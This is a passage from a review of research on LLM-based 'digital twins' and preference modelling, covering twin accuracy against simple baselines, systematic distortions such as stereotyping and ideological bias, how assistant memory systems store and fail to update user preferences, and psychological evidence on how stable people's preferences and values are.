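Peng and colleagues, several of whom helped create the original dataset, ran 19 new studies with the same participants. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, covering subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of false news. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part. Many of the tasks were new, so the model couldn't have learned their results from published papers.

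The main analysis used GPT-4.1 and compared full twins with three simpler alternatives.

| Information about the person | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins' accuracy is slightly higher than the 71.72% that had looked encouraging a few months earlier, but comparing them with simpler predictions changed the conclusion. Full twins beat random answers by 0.119, while the same model without any personal data beat them by 0.105, or 88% as much. The full twins' advantage over predictions from 14 demographic answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

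Personal data did more for the correlation across people, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. It was still low. If answers follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%. (The correlation without personal data isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

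The results behind these averages vary widely between questions. When participants rated how much they felt a lack of control, the full twins' answers correlated with theirs at 0.555 and the demographic twins' at 0.105. Accuracy was only slightly higher for the full twins, at 0.907 compared with 0.892, so they ranked people much better but their answers were not much closer to the real ones. Correlations tended to be higher for questions about personality and social understanding, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good.

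### How both sets of results can hold

Part of the difference arises because Peng and colleagues correlate across people, whereas Park and colleagues correlate within each person. A within-person correlation can be high even if a twin captures only what people in general are like. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 were 4.00 for agreeableness, 3.93 for conscientiousness, 3.75 for openness, 2.87 for extraversion and 2.71 for neuroticism. If a map gave every user these averages, its correlation with a woman who scored 4.2, 3.5, 4.1, 2.4 and 3.0 on the same traits would be 0.85, although it contained nothing specific to her.

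Park and colleagues' figures show the same effect. Their demographic twins reached a seemingly high correlation of 0.73 on personality, but the average error of 0.65 points was no better than predicting the sample average for everyone. Twins given interviews and surveys reached 0.86 and cut the error to 0.47, about halfway to people's own retest error of 0.30. Personal data improved the predictions, but by much less than a correlation of 0.86 suggests when compared with zero.

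The correlation method can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues' twins also did well on exact matches. A likely reason is that their survey questions were closer to the information in the prompt. A twin given someone's answers on religion, family and confidence in institutions has a good basis for predicting further answers on those subjects. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions about hiring software from personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

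To test how much information those questionnaires contained, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that fits many small decision trees, separately on each outcome using other participants' answers. Even when trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in the questionnaires, which would limit how much a better language model could help. The twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is respectable given that they had seen no one's answers to the question.

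Some favourable results also concern averages, which don't require any knowledge of individuals. Stanford HAI reports, for instance, that the first Stanford twins replicated four of five published experiments. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling a set of synthetic answers among participants would preserve the average and the spread but destroy all information about who gave which answer. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Columbia data and found that twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differ from the average. Average effects might be enough for someone testing a public policy, but an agent with one user needs information about that person.

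### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers differ from people's in five systematic ways. Park and colleagues later looked for several of these differences in twins built with richer data and a newer model.

Insufficient individuation means that a twin's answers stay too close to the answers the model would give for anybody. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, answers varied less among twins than among people. On average, a full twin's answers differed from those of the model with no personal data by 0.175 of the answer scale, and from the actual person's by 0.252. Toubia and colleagues had earlier found an extreme case in which participants were split between two gambles but every twin chose the safer one. Interviews greatly reduced this problem. Park and colleagues' best twins matched the person on 73% of questions and the generic model on 64%, whereas demographic twins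 matched the person on 61% and the generic model on 75%.

A twin stereotypes when it answers as a typical member of the person's demographic group would. The Columbia twins' answers differed by only 0.132 of the scale from those of twins given only demographics. Stereotyping matters most in politics. Park and colleagues measured how strongly attitudes on separate subjects correlate with being liberal or conservative. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 among demographic twins and 0.38 among twins given interviews and surveys. The twin of a conservative who favours stricter gun laws would therefore be too likely to oppose them.

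This exaggeration is easy to miss because it pushes liberals and conservatives in opposite directions. Across the questions related to ideology, the twins' average lean was at most 0.03 standard deviations, so an audit that checked only averages would find them almost perfectly neutral. An agent that relied on a twin to choose news or charities would still be choosing for someone more partisan than the actual user.

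Representation bias is a difference in accuracy between groups. The Columbia twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Some of this may reflect how consistently each group answers. Among Park and colleagues' participants, retest agreement differed by up to 3.5 percentage points between education groups. Accuracy differed between those groups by 6.9 points for demographic twins but only 2.7 for twins with interviews and surveys, so richer data appears to have removed the part of the education gap that came from the twins. For religious attendance, however, the accuracy gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with the richer data.

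Ideological bias shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The Columbia twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts, rated online targeting as less intrusive and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. In Toubia and colleagues' earlier test, about 45% of participants supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of twins opposed them. An agent that relied on such a twin might share its user's data more freely than she would. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean, which suggests that the size of the bias depends on the model and the data, so developers would have to measure it for each system.

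Hyper-rationality means that twins show more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they represent. When Toubia and colleagues asked for the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of the people who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. Refusing may be a mistake, but an agent that consented for a user who would have refused would act against her wishes. Interviews and surveys did not reduce this distortion in Park and colleagues' economic games, where the twins' choices leaned towards the options that earned the most money.

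People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected. The Columbia twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in a newly written one, probably because the model had already learned the published result. A twin that shows well-known biases may therefore only be repeating published findings.

### Newer models, more data and more training

Changing the model has made little difference to the Columbia results. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Their highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1, set to answer with little randomness. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran mostly newer models on Toubia and colleagues' 17 test tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best model only matched the small 2025 model in the first test.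 Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

Newer models differ in which human biases they reproduce. Zhang and Ma found 11 of 16 biases in twins run on DeepSeek V4-Flash, but only 5 in twins run on Gemma-4-31B-it. Gemma did better on several of their other tests, so a developer can't assume that a model that does well on one measure will do well on the rest.

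Park and colleagues' results look more hopeful. With interviews and surveys, their twins on Claude Opus 5.5 reach 92% of people's own consistency, compared with the 86% cited for the earlier version. Demographic twins improved only from 74% to 76%. If the two versions are otherwise comparable, the newer model mainly made better use of the interviews and surveys. Zhang and Ma's results don't rule this out, because most of the models in their study are open-weight systems rather than the strongest available in 2026.

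More information helps up to a point. *Synthetic Personalities* built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household panel and tested them on 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.590, enough to rank two people correctly about 70% of the time. These figures are far above the Columbia ones, and again the twins predicted part of a survey from the rest of it. Most of the benefit came from the three-quarters of the panel's questions on which people's answers varied most. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

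Asking relevant questions seems to matter more than asking many. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality, using only the most closely related answers was nearly as accurate as using everything known about the person. Using demographics alone was much less accurate. In a second dataset, from the pandemic, telling the model the date or what was happening at the time changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. A travel agent should therefore learn more from a dozen questions about past trips than from a long general personality test, though these studies didn't test travel.

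The format of the information matters less, and findings about it conflict. Accuracy fell by almost four points when Toubia and colleagues replaced the full answers with a summary, and the German twins also did better with the original answers than with a written portrait. But Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full file performed about as well.

With interviews and surveys in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B matched 69.0% of survey answers before training and 75.2% after, the highest score in Park and colleagues' study. Training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the high score depended on the personal data. But the model had learned from other people's answers to the test questions. A company could do this if thousands of its users had all faced the same choice, but it wouldn't help with a choice that's new to everyone. On the economic games, the trained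 model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

Training helped less in the Columbia data. Toubia and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 examples and got 69.61%, slightly below the untrained version. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on millions of human choices in psychology experiments, but it did worse than GPT-4.1.

A less demanding remedy is to correct the twins' answers afterward. Zhang and Ma used real answers from part of their sample to estimate how far off the twins were on each question, then adjusted the rest. This nearly eliminated errors in the averages but hardly changed the correlations across people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that human data can correct a shared error but can't add information about individuals that is missing from the predictions. They also tested a deliberately easy case, a study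 of what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other, where party membership bears directly on the answer. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some measures there too, but didn't reliably reduce the number of people the researchers would still need to survey.

### People far from the average

Zhang and Ma also found that on all 17 tasks, the twins' predictions were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones.

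Some of this is unavoidable. With weak information, the forecast with the smallest squared error stays near the average, because a guess far from it is usually wrong. Under standard assumptions, such a forecast moves a fraction r² of the way from the average to the person's true answer, where r is the correlation across people. Suppose the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. People who answer 7 would get a prediction of about 4.1 when r is 0.2, and about 5.0 when r is 0.59. Both forecasts are the best available, but they are badly wrong for the users with the strongest preferences, who may also mind the errors most.

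More relevant information should therefore improve predictions for people at the extremes, and it did in Zhang and Ma's personality tests. Predictions were pulled least towards the middle when the prompt contained either everything known about the person or the answers most closely related to personality.

Social media posts seem to be a much poorer source. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as each person would. The predictions weren't consistently better than answers the models gave without any posts, or than random draws from the general distribution of scores. They were most accurate for people near the middle of a trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often predicted scores near the middle, or did well at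 one end of the scale and badly at the other. Adding more posts didn't steadily reduce the error.

The models in this study, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old by the standards of 2026. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the person's trait scores instead of the posts, it turned them into consistent answers fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4 could portray an unusually anxious person when it had the score, and its difficulty was largely in detecting the anxiety from the person's posts.

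### From answers to values

All these tests concern opinions, personality traits or choices rather than the priorities behind them. Toubia and colleagues' questionnaire includes scales for environmental values, for individualism and collectivism, and for how much people care about status compared with getting along with others. Neither the questionnaire nor the outcomes that Park and colleagues tested include Schwartz's scale. A twin can predict a user's view on taxes from her party and income without information about whether she ranks security above achievement, so accurate predictions of her opinions are only indirect evidence that it has her values right.

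A direct test would also need to compare the twin with a baseline that gives everyone the average ranking of values. Schwartz's theory concerns each person's own ranking, so the natural score is a correlation computed within each person. The baseline would do well on that score if most people put the same few values near the top. The twin would have to score higher than the baseline and also correctly identify which of two users cares more about security.

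The economic games come closest to testing values in action because they measure how much of their own money people will give up for someone else. They are also the tests where hours of interviews and surveys added nothing to the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of themselves may not show how they act on their values when something is at stake. They propose adding questions about how a person would divide money with others, or records of what people do on their computers.

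## Learning preferences from conversation and noticing when they change

Most assistants have to learn users' preferences from ordinary conversation, because few people will sit through an interview about their life story before getting help with a task like booking a train. Conversation can supply far more material than a questionnaire, but people mention their preferences in passing and seldom say when an old one no longer applies. Some of the preferences an assistant saves will therefore be out of date by the time it uses them.

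### How an assistant's memory works

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless a program saves some text and puts it back into a later prompt. A memory system does this by having a model extract short statements about the user from each conversation. The model may also infer preferences she never stated. The system stores the results, retrieves the relevant ones when she makes a new request, and revises any that conflict with what she says later.

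*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces an extraction prompt modelled on Mem0, a memory framework for AI agents. The model may extract at most 16 memories, each a short sentence labelled as a fact, preference, intention, rule or "other", and may not invent information. In an example error from a checking prompt in *SaliMory* (2026), a user says she is thinking about getting a dog, and the system saves "User owns a dog".

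Each inference adds another chance of error. If the traveller says she spent a flight gripping the armrest, the system may infer a fear of flying, and from that a preference for trains. If each step is right 80% of the time, both are right 64% of the time. Some systems save a confidence figure with each statement. The Mem0 prompt's format has no field for one, so a guess looks the same as something she said.

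The wording of a memory entry affects whether the system can find it later. Under the instructions in *Uni-Mem* (2026), each entry should cover one event, preference, decision or relationship, usually in one or two sentences, with real dates. If a user says on 11 May that something happened "on Monday", the entry should give that Monday's date. The program typically converts each entry and the new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the entries closest to the request. In *Uni-Mem*, a separate model then answers from those entries, so it can't use anything the search missed.

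*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, who had requested their own data under European privacy law. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request, judging by whether the user's message contained words such as "remember" or "save". About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

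Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This is a lower standard than describing the person accurately. If someone calls herself hopeless at decisions after a bad week, the system may record her words faithfully in an entry that misdescribes her for the next year.

### Lasting preferences and passing wishes

A choice can reflect a lasting preference or only the occasion. Someone who wants short answers on a busy working day may enjoy long ones at the weekend. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two statistically. Their system compresses records of which of two responses a person preferred into codes from a limited set that all users share. A shopper who likes brief product descriptions and a manager who likes brief reports can get the same code, and the codes tend to omit details of the occasion.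 The system then combines a user's codes with the current situation to predict what they would prefer now. It did better than earlier methods, notably in difficult tests where the situation changed.

No method of this kind can separate things that always occur together in the data. If the traveller has used her agent only for work trips, her preference for hotels near the station may come from her taste or from her job. The agent can at least save the occasion along with the preference, so that it checks before applying the preference to her holidays.

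Even within a single conversation, a user's stated requirement may not decide her choice. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who agrees that some blue jeans are the right size but asks for other options, and eventually chooses grey trousers. An accurate memory of her size wouldn't help the assistant choose between the two. For each item, the paper's system estimates how likely her words would be if she wanted it and if she didn't, then ranks the items by the ratio. "Any other options?" is an unlikely reply from someone who wants the jeans, so they move down the ranking.

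On one set of shopping dialogues, the system's first choice was right 38.8% of the time, versus 31.9% without comparing likelihoods and 29.2% for GPT-4o given worked examples. The method helps, but its first choice was still wrong in most cases.

### Asking questions and learning from history

An assistant can also ask users what they prefer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models uncover preferences that a user doesn't volunteer. In its question-answering task, GPT-4o plays a user who has one to three hidden preferences and answers truthfully, but only when asked. The assistant may ask up to ten questions, and after each answer it drafts a full reply to the user's original request. GPT-4o also judges the drafts, and the conversation ends as a success when one satisfies every hidden preference. The benchmark also includes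 personalised summaries and 20 Questions.

Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of things to discover. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then restaurant style, and got its answer with a third question about dietary restrictions. After the user mentioned liking authentic Indian dishes, Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions, local specialities and festivals, and reached dietary restrictions only on the fifth question.

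All four assistants in the test were small models that are now old, so the scores don't indicate what current systems can do. The test was also easier than real use. A draft that happened to suit the user counted as a success even if the assistant hadn't discovered her preference. The judge also ended the conversation at the right moment, whereas a real agent has to decide for itself when it has asked enough.

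A returning user has already revealed many preferences by liking some replies and disliking others. *ComPASS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from these reactions. Simulated users, who each prefer some tools and dislike others, describe a situation such as a worrying medical appointment. The assistant picks one of 12 tools, such as a music recommender or an appointment manager, before replying. The user marks each reply as good or bad for 12 exchanges, and a language model then scores the next three replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the user's preferences.

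The table gives those scores for five of the models. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models received a written profile of the user's background and preferences. Its scores are averages over all 15 of her situations.

| Model | No history | With history | Written profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.83 | 2.94 | 3.39 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.46 | 2.65 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.62 |
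| Qwen3-8B | 2.32 | 2.15 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for the task | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.66 |

With the history, all five large models scored 0.10 to 0.19 points higher, while all three general-purpose small models scored 0.17 or 0.18 points lower. The same small models scored higher with a written profile, so they could use a stated preference but couldn't infer one from a series of good and bad marks. Fine-tuning on synthetic histories fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model.

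The large models' gains are also modest, between a fifth and a third of the difference a written profile made, though the two tests cover different situations. The scoring model's ratings of preference fit correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.4 to 0.6).

### When a life event changes a preference

In both of these tests the user's preferences stay fixed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices that a preference has changed when nobody tells it. A program keeps a hidden record of a simulated user's preferences and links related ones, such as diet and choice of restaurant. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When one does, a language model invents the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The user mentions the event in conversation without stating what she now prefers, although she may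 express it later.

After six months of this, or about 4,300 messages, the model under test receives a new request and five possible replies, each suited to a different preference. One reply fits the user's current preference. If that preference has changed, another reply usually fits the old one. The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users.

Li and colleagues based the 15% on a study of real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants repeatedly rated their everyday preferences and named six that a planned event might affect. After 17.5% of the 470 events in the analysis, two to five of those six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The analysis doesn't include a comparable figure for periods without an event, so some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency. The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data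 annotation or AI training.

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. These figures don't estimate how often an assistant would err in practice, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the full history, about one candidate in eleven. With a looser filter, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%.

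All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points (25.1% against 27.9%), so most of what makes the main benchmark hard also applies to preferences that never changed. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. That excess came almost entirely from conversations written by OpenAI's o3, where the share was 38.2%, compared with about 25% for the other two models that wrote conversations. Under the looser filter, outdated replies made up a much larger share of the errors, at 54.3%.

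A smaller experiment with two newer models isolates the failure better. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations relevant to the preference, which cut the typical history from about 117,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to 5,300. They then added one sentence in which the user says that her preference changed after the event and states her new preference. The table gives the share of correct answers.

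| Text the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The models often failed because they didn't draw the conclusion from the event, not because they couldn't find the right passage among thousands of messages. Removing the irrelevant material didn't help either model, but the added sentence raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. On the questions from conversations written by Gemini 3 Flash, the gains were 24 and 16 points.

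The added sentence names the new preference, so a model could score higher just by matching words. Li and colleagues therefore tried a paraphrase that conveys the preference without naming it, and an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. For GPT-6 Astra, the paraphrase added 16.9 points and the inbox sentence added none, which is strong evidence that the model had missed the change. For Gemini 4 Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the inbox sentence added 4.6, so much of its gain may not come from learning of the change.

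Even with the change spelled out, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong. Some of the replies are probably ambiguous, since both models identified the preference behind a single reply only about 82% of the time. People could usually infer a user's new preference from her old one and her account of the event. The majority vote of three annotators matched the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions.

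Those 60 questions, like all the benchmark's questions about changed preferences, come from cases where the event did change something. An agent can't tell in advance which events will. If the 17.5% from the human study is roughly right, more than four in five events cause no shift of this kind, and an agent that rewrote its map after each one would introduce more errors than it removed. After a promotion or a bereavement, it would do better to lower its confidence in the related entries until it has more evidence.

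### The step at which a stale entry survives

One of the simulated users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks the assistant to talk with her. When she asks for more stories, it describes artisans restoring a weathered mural, and she tells it to keep to that style next time. That autumn there is a fire at the restaurant, a community rebuilding effort and a national heritage award. By the end of November, the hidden record of what she prefers when she needs support has changed from stories to a step-by-step plan. On 4 December, the day before a radio debate about the rezoning of her block, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps to prepare, while a reply based on her old preference has her picture herself walking to City Hall at dawn.

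A typical memory system would correctly save in September that she likes stories when she needs support, and in the autumn it would correctly save the fire and the award. It would fail at revising the old entry. To decide whether a new entry replaces an old one, the system looks for existing entries on a similar subject. The fire resembles other entries about the restaurant but has nothing obvious in common with a taste for stories, so the system never compares the two. The old entry stays, with no sign that it is in doubt.

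Retrieval then makes the error harder to catch. A search for entries related to encouragement brings up the stories and leaves out the fire. In Li and colleagues' tests, a standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have included it for 22.1%. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with keyword search and about 40% with search by meaning. GPT-4.1 scored about the same with Mem0's memories as with the full history, at just under 20%. Telling a model to write down any preference that had changed, and why, didn't solve the problem either, as the last row of the table shows.

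*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures with changes that are easier to infer. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg and later asks for a commuting plan. The best model tested handled 55.2% of such cases correctly. Models often retrieved the new information but didn't act on it, and they tended to go along with requests that assumed the old situation still held. The paper recommends updating all affected entries when new information arrives. On learning of the broken leg, the system would look for everything the injury affects, including the cycling, and revise those entries before anyone asks about commuting.

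That seems the right place for the repair, but the system has to be careful about what it deletes. In another *STALE* example, a user finds a scorpion in her boot during a spell of dry heat, and the intended conclusion is that she no longer lives in Portland. But she might be on holiday. If she is, a system that had marked her address as doubtful could recover from the mistake much more easily than one that had overwritten it.

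### When the map confirms itself

An entry can also stay wrong because the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent puts the chance that the traveller prefers large hotels to guesthouses at 60%, so it shows her five large hotels. She needs somewhere to stay and books one. If she would do that 95% of the time when she prefers large hotels and 85% of the time when she doesn't, her booking should raise the estimate only to about 63%. An agent that counts each acceptance as confirmation will grow confident on almost no evidence. It would learn more from her choice if the list included some guesthouses. If she would then choose a large hotel 80% of the time with the preference and 30% without it, the same booking would raise the estimate to 80%.

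In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report a large randomised experiment in which an outside intervention interrupted a loop of this kind. A short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who received the promotion, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

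According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so their behaviour gave it almost no evidence of the mistake. When the campaign showed them the videos, they watched, and the recommender changed what it showed them afterwards. The experiment doesn't measure how often acceptance strengthens a wrong entry, but it suggests that routine feedback can leave one in place until something outside the feedback loop intervenes.

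The platform's corrected estimate was of what people will watch at three in the morning. Some of those viewers may have wanted to be asleep, which viewing data can't show. An agent that learns a values map only from what a user accepts has the same problem. It could test the map's entries by sometimes including an option the map predicts the user will reject, though a few suggestions would be worse as a result.

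### The limits of simulated users

The latent-preference benchmark, *ComPASS*, *HorizonBench* and *STALE* all use language models to play the user. This gives researchers a correct answer to score against, which real conversations rarely provide, but the results may not apply to real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and of African American Vernacular English, a dialect in which emotion software also overestimates anger.

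Language models are also unreliable judges of personalisation. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict if real users would like particular parts of a personalised research tool's output. None did better than always giving the more common answer.

Unlike real users, simulated users also have a settled preference for the assistant to find. The traveller who asked for restaurants rated at least 3.8 couldn't say how much lower a rating she would accept. A benchmark that stores an answer for her in advance can't test how an agent handles a preference she hasn't formed yet.

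## How consistent people are, and how well those close to them predict them

People's inconsistency limits how well any record of their tastes can predict their choices. Even an ideal map would sometimes be wrong about a traveller who picks an aisle seat one week and a window seat the next under the same circumstances. We can also compare a map's accuracy with that of people who know the user. When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors often ask her husband or daughter what she would want, and researchers have measured how often such relatives are right.

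### How closely people repeat themselves

The largest body of data concerns risk preference. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures of it from 579,114 people in long-running surveys. People said how willing they were to take risks, reported how often they did risky things such as smoking, or chose between gambles. The team used correlations between survey rounds to estimate each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

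Reliability was 0.61 for self-described willingness and 0.25 for choices. For reported frequency, it averaged 0.60 but ranged from 0.18 for ethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking. Self-descriptions were more reliable than choices probably partly because people can draw on many remembered occasions when describing themselves, while a choice between gambles is a single unusual occasion and also depends on skill with numbers. Choice tasks can be more reliable than 0.25, however. *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* estimated people's risk preferences at up to four visits, and its estimates correlated between visits at 0.57 for people without a psychiatric disorder and 0.54 for people with depression.

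*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients kept the same preferences about end-of-life care, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably.

Dividing a map's score by people's own consistency inflates the score most when that consistency is low. The table shows the adjusted scores for a map whose predictions correlate at 0.20 with people's answers, using the reliability of each type of measure.

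| Measure of risk preference | Reliability | 0.20 divided by reliability | Highest correlation a map could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness | 0.61 | 33% | 0.78 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 | 33% | 0.77 |
| Choices between gambles | 0.25 | 80% | 0.50 |

The map is equally weak in all three rows, but in the last row it appears to be most of the way to perfect. The highest correlation a map could reach, shown in the last column, is higher than the reliability. Suppose each answer is a lasting tendency plus random error that is independent each time. Two rounds of answers then correlate at the reliability, because both contain error. A map that captured the tendency exactly would have no error, so it would correlate with one round at the square root of the reliability. For choices between gambles, that is 0.50, or 200% of the retest figure.

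The same happens with exact matches. A traveller who has an 80% chance of taking the aisle seat on each trip, whatever she chose before, repeats her previous choice on 68% of trips (0.8² + 0.2²), while a map that always predicts the aisle is right on 80% of trips.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Some psychologists doubt that people always have a settled preference, so the variation in retest figures may not just be noise around one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of gambles with similar expected winnings, one a likely small win and the other a long shot at a larger sum. The students chose which gamble to play, and later put a price on each. 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely win. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected a flaw in the method, but found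 the same reversal when they paid people according to their decisions. An agent that asks its user for prices could therefore record the opposite ranking from one that watches what she chooses.

People can also misremember what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Hall's team later repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. A user's explanation of a small choice is therefore weak evidence about her values. The stakes in these studies were low and the options often similar, so the results don't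 mean that someone would fail to notice the wrong job or the wrong city.

People's predictions of their own later feelings often exaggerate how much an event will affect them. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the first few years after getting or being refused a permanent post. Their forecasts for the two outcomes differed by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. Among people who had already had the decision, the difference in happiness between those who got the post and those who didn't was only about half a point. Later studies found similar exaggeration for other events, but Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that part of it comes from a mismatch in the questions. People forecast how they will feel about the event, then report how they feel in general. When the questions matched, forecasts were much more accurate. Gilbert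 and his co-author Timothy Wilson dispute this interpretation.

Choices also depend on the state someone is in. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2006), 35 male students answered questions about sex either in an ordinary state or while sexually aroused. On a scale from 0 to 100, their stated likelihood of always using a condom with a new partner was 88 in the ordinary state and 69 when aroused. Roland Imhoff and Alexander Schmidt (2014) later found that arousal affected both men and women, but only in their sexual decisions. Hunger affects everyday choices. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) had office workers choose a snack a week in advance. Of those due to receive it at a hungry time of day, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry while choosing, compared with 56% if they had just eaten. A map could record this variation, unlike random error, if the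 agent knows which state its user was in.

### Why values may last longer

People care much more about their values than about gambles, snacks or photographs. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* cites an eight-year study of 270 young adults that found "substantial stability in basic personal values". In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used surveys of German peace activists over 18 years and of the wider German population over 26 years, and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

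Evidence over such long periods is rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that follow the same adults, most of them for three years or less. Other studies compare people of different ages at one time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports that in these studies, older people give more weight to conservation and to concern for others. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of ageing from that of growing up in a different period. Everyone's concern for security could also shift with age without changing how people rank on it, and a map that stores only how a user compares with other people would miss that shift.

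In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) compared people's values with their narrower preferences in a single session. Fifteen people aged 40 and over trained a GPT-4o agent to decide for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They listed the activities and goals that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then faced five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. The activities they valued hardly changed between scenarios, but their goals for care and ratings of pain and cost changed more. One woman lowered both ratings from 5 to 1 after a scenario about moving to a nursing home.

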